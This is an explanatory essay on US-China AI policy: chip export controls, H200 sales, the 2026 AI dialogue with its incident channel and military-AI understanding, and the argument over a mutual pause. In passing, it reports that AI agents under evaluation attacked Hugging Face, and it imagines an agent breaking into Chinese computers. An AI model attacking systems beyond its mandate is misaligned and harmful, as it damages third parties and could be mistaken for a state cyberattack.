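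H200 sales are a partial test of why China is making its own chips. If the only reason were that it couldn't buy American ones, approval of the H200 should have brought large orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few, because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Relaxing the controls no longer seems to slow this effort, though earlier bans may have started it by showing Beijing that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

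The controls have probably made China more determined to produce chips but less able to, so American leverage in negotiations will last for some years but not indefinitely. Offering H200s to China is worth little while Beijing discourages companies from buying them. Access to newer chips abroad may be worth more, since Beijing protested strongly when the United States restricted chip rentals.

If AI becomes dangerous quickly, it matters less how soon the leverage runs out. Ding doubts that AI will transform economies or armies within a few years. He has studied more than ten technologies with broad uses, and one of them, electricity, took decades to change armies. On that timescale, China could have its own supply of advanced chips before AI mattered much to national power, and the controls would have had large downsides and little benefit. But some dangers don't depend on widespread use.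 The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's evaluation. If such accidents are the main reason for an agreement, the period that matters could be the next few years, while China still needs American chips.

### What the dialogue has produced

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that the administration changed course in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Fear seems to have restarted the talks, since Washington had neither lifted the chip controls nor offered to trade them away. This fits the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the laggard changes its behaviour if it fears catastrophe but not if its chip supply is cut.

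| 2026 | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May | To start a dialogue on AI | Most of the agenda |
| September | To meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what information to share |
| November | That people should always take part in major military decisions that use AI | How the rule would work, and how anyone would check it |

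The US government calls its AI dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their descriptions of it are otherwise nearly identical.

The incident channel could be useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because an AI agent that breaks into Chinese computers might look like an American cyberattack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The September statements announced that the two governments would establish such a system, but in November they had agreed only in principle to explore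 it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Better tests in both countries would reduce some risks without requiring either to give up its position in the race, but they would slow development only if a failed test could delay a model.

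The understanding on military AI came from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it is known mainly from Bessent's account, because neither government put it in a written statement. In China's account of the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a much more general aim (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

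The meeting went ahead three days after the new rule on rented chips, and Beijing's summary of the meeting did not mention the controls. That counts against the strongest claim in The Cairo Review, that the controls rule out progress on safety, but it doesn't show that China would accept limits that required it to give up more under the same conditions. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

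Supporters of the controls can't claim success either, but Washington hasn't tried their strategy. It has not offered to lift any restriction in return for limits on Chinese AI, and it doesn't seem to have tightened the rules in November to gain leverage. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the new rule to the scandal around Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Chinese scholar Chen Hong told Global Times that domestic pressure and rivalry between departments were behind it.

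In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Separate meetings would make it easier to agree on small matters such as incident reports. But if negotiators can't discuss chips and AI limits together, they can't trade one for the other.

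### A mutual pause, with the lead as a fallback

Some people who want AI development to stop think a lead is a poor substitute for an agreement. In their view, superintelligence is likely to end badly whichever country builds it first, so a few extra months for American developers would help little. They also fear that if the United States tries to win first and negotiate later, it will lose China's trust and may still not win. They would seek an agreement first, and try to outpace China only if it refused.

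The usual reply is that the lead is there in case talks fail, which is likely. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, said in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. The dialogue has since begun, but Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. Some members of Congress want much more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

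The disagreement depends on how much the controls affect the chance of an agreement. One co-author of the AI 2040 plan guessed that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-managed ten-year slowdown and 20% without one. If easing the controls raised the chance of such a slowdown from 10% to 15%, the overall chance of a great future would rise by almost four percentage points. Easing them would then be worthwhile unless the smaller lead reduced the 20% to less than about 16%. If easing the controls did nothing for the chance of an agreement, even a small benefit from the lead would be a reason to keep them. And if supporters are right that China signs only under pressure, easing them early would reduce both the chance of an agreement and the chance of a great future without one.

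Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an offer, but the United States could make one without giving up its fallback. Rentals would be a safer offer than sales because the United States can end them if talks fail. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department could license more rentals as China accepted limits and inspections, and stop if China broke its word. Bessent is well placed to propose this, since he leads the dialogue and his department helped write the rule. So far he has presented the restrictions as a way to protect the American lead, and he expects no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports.
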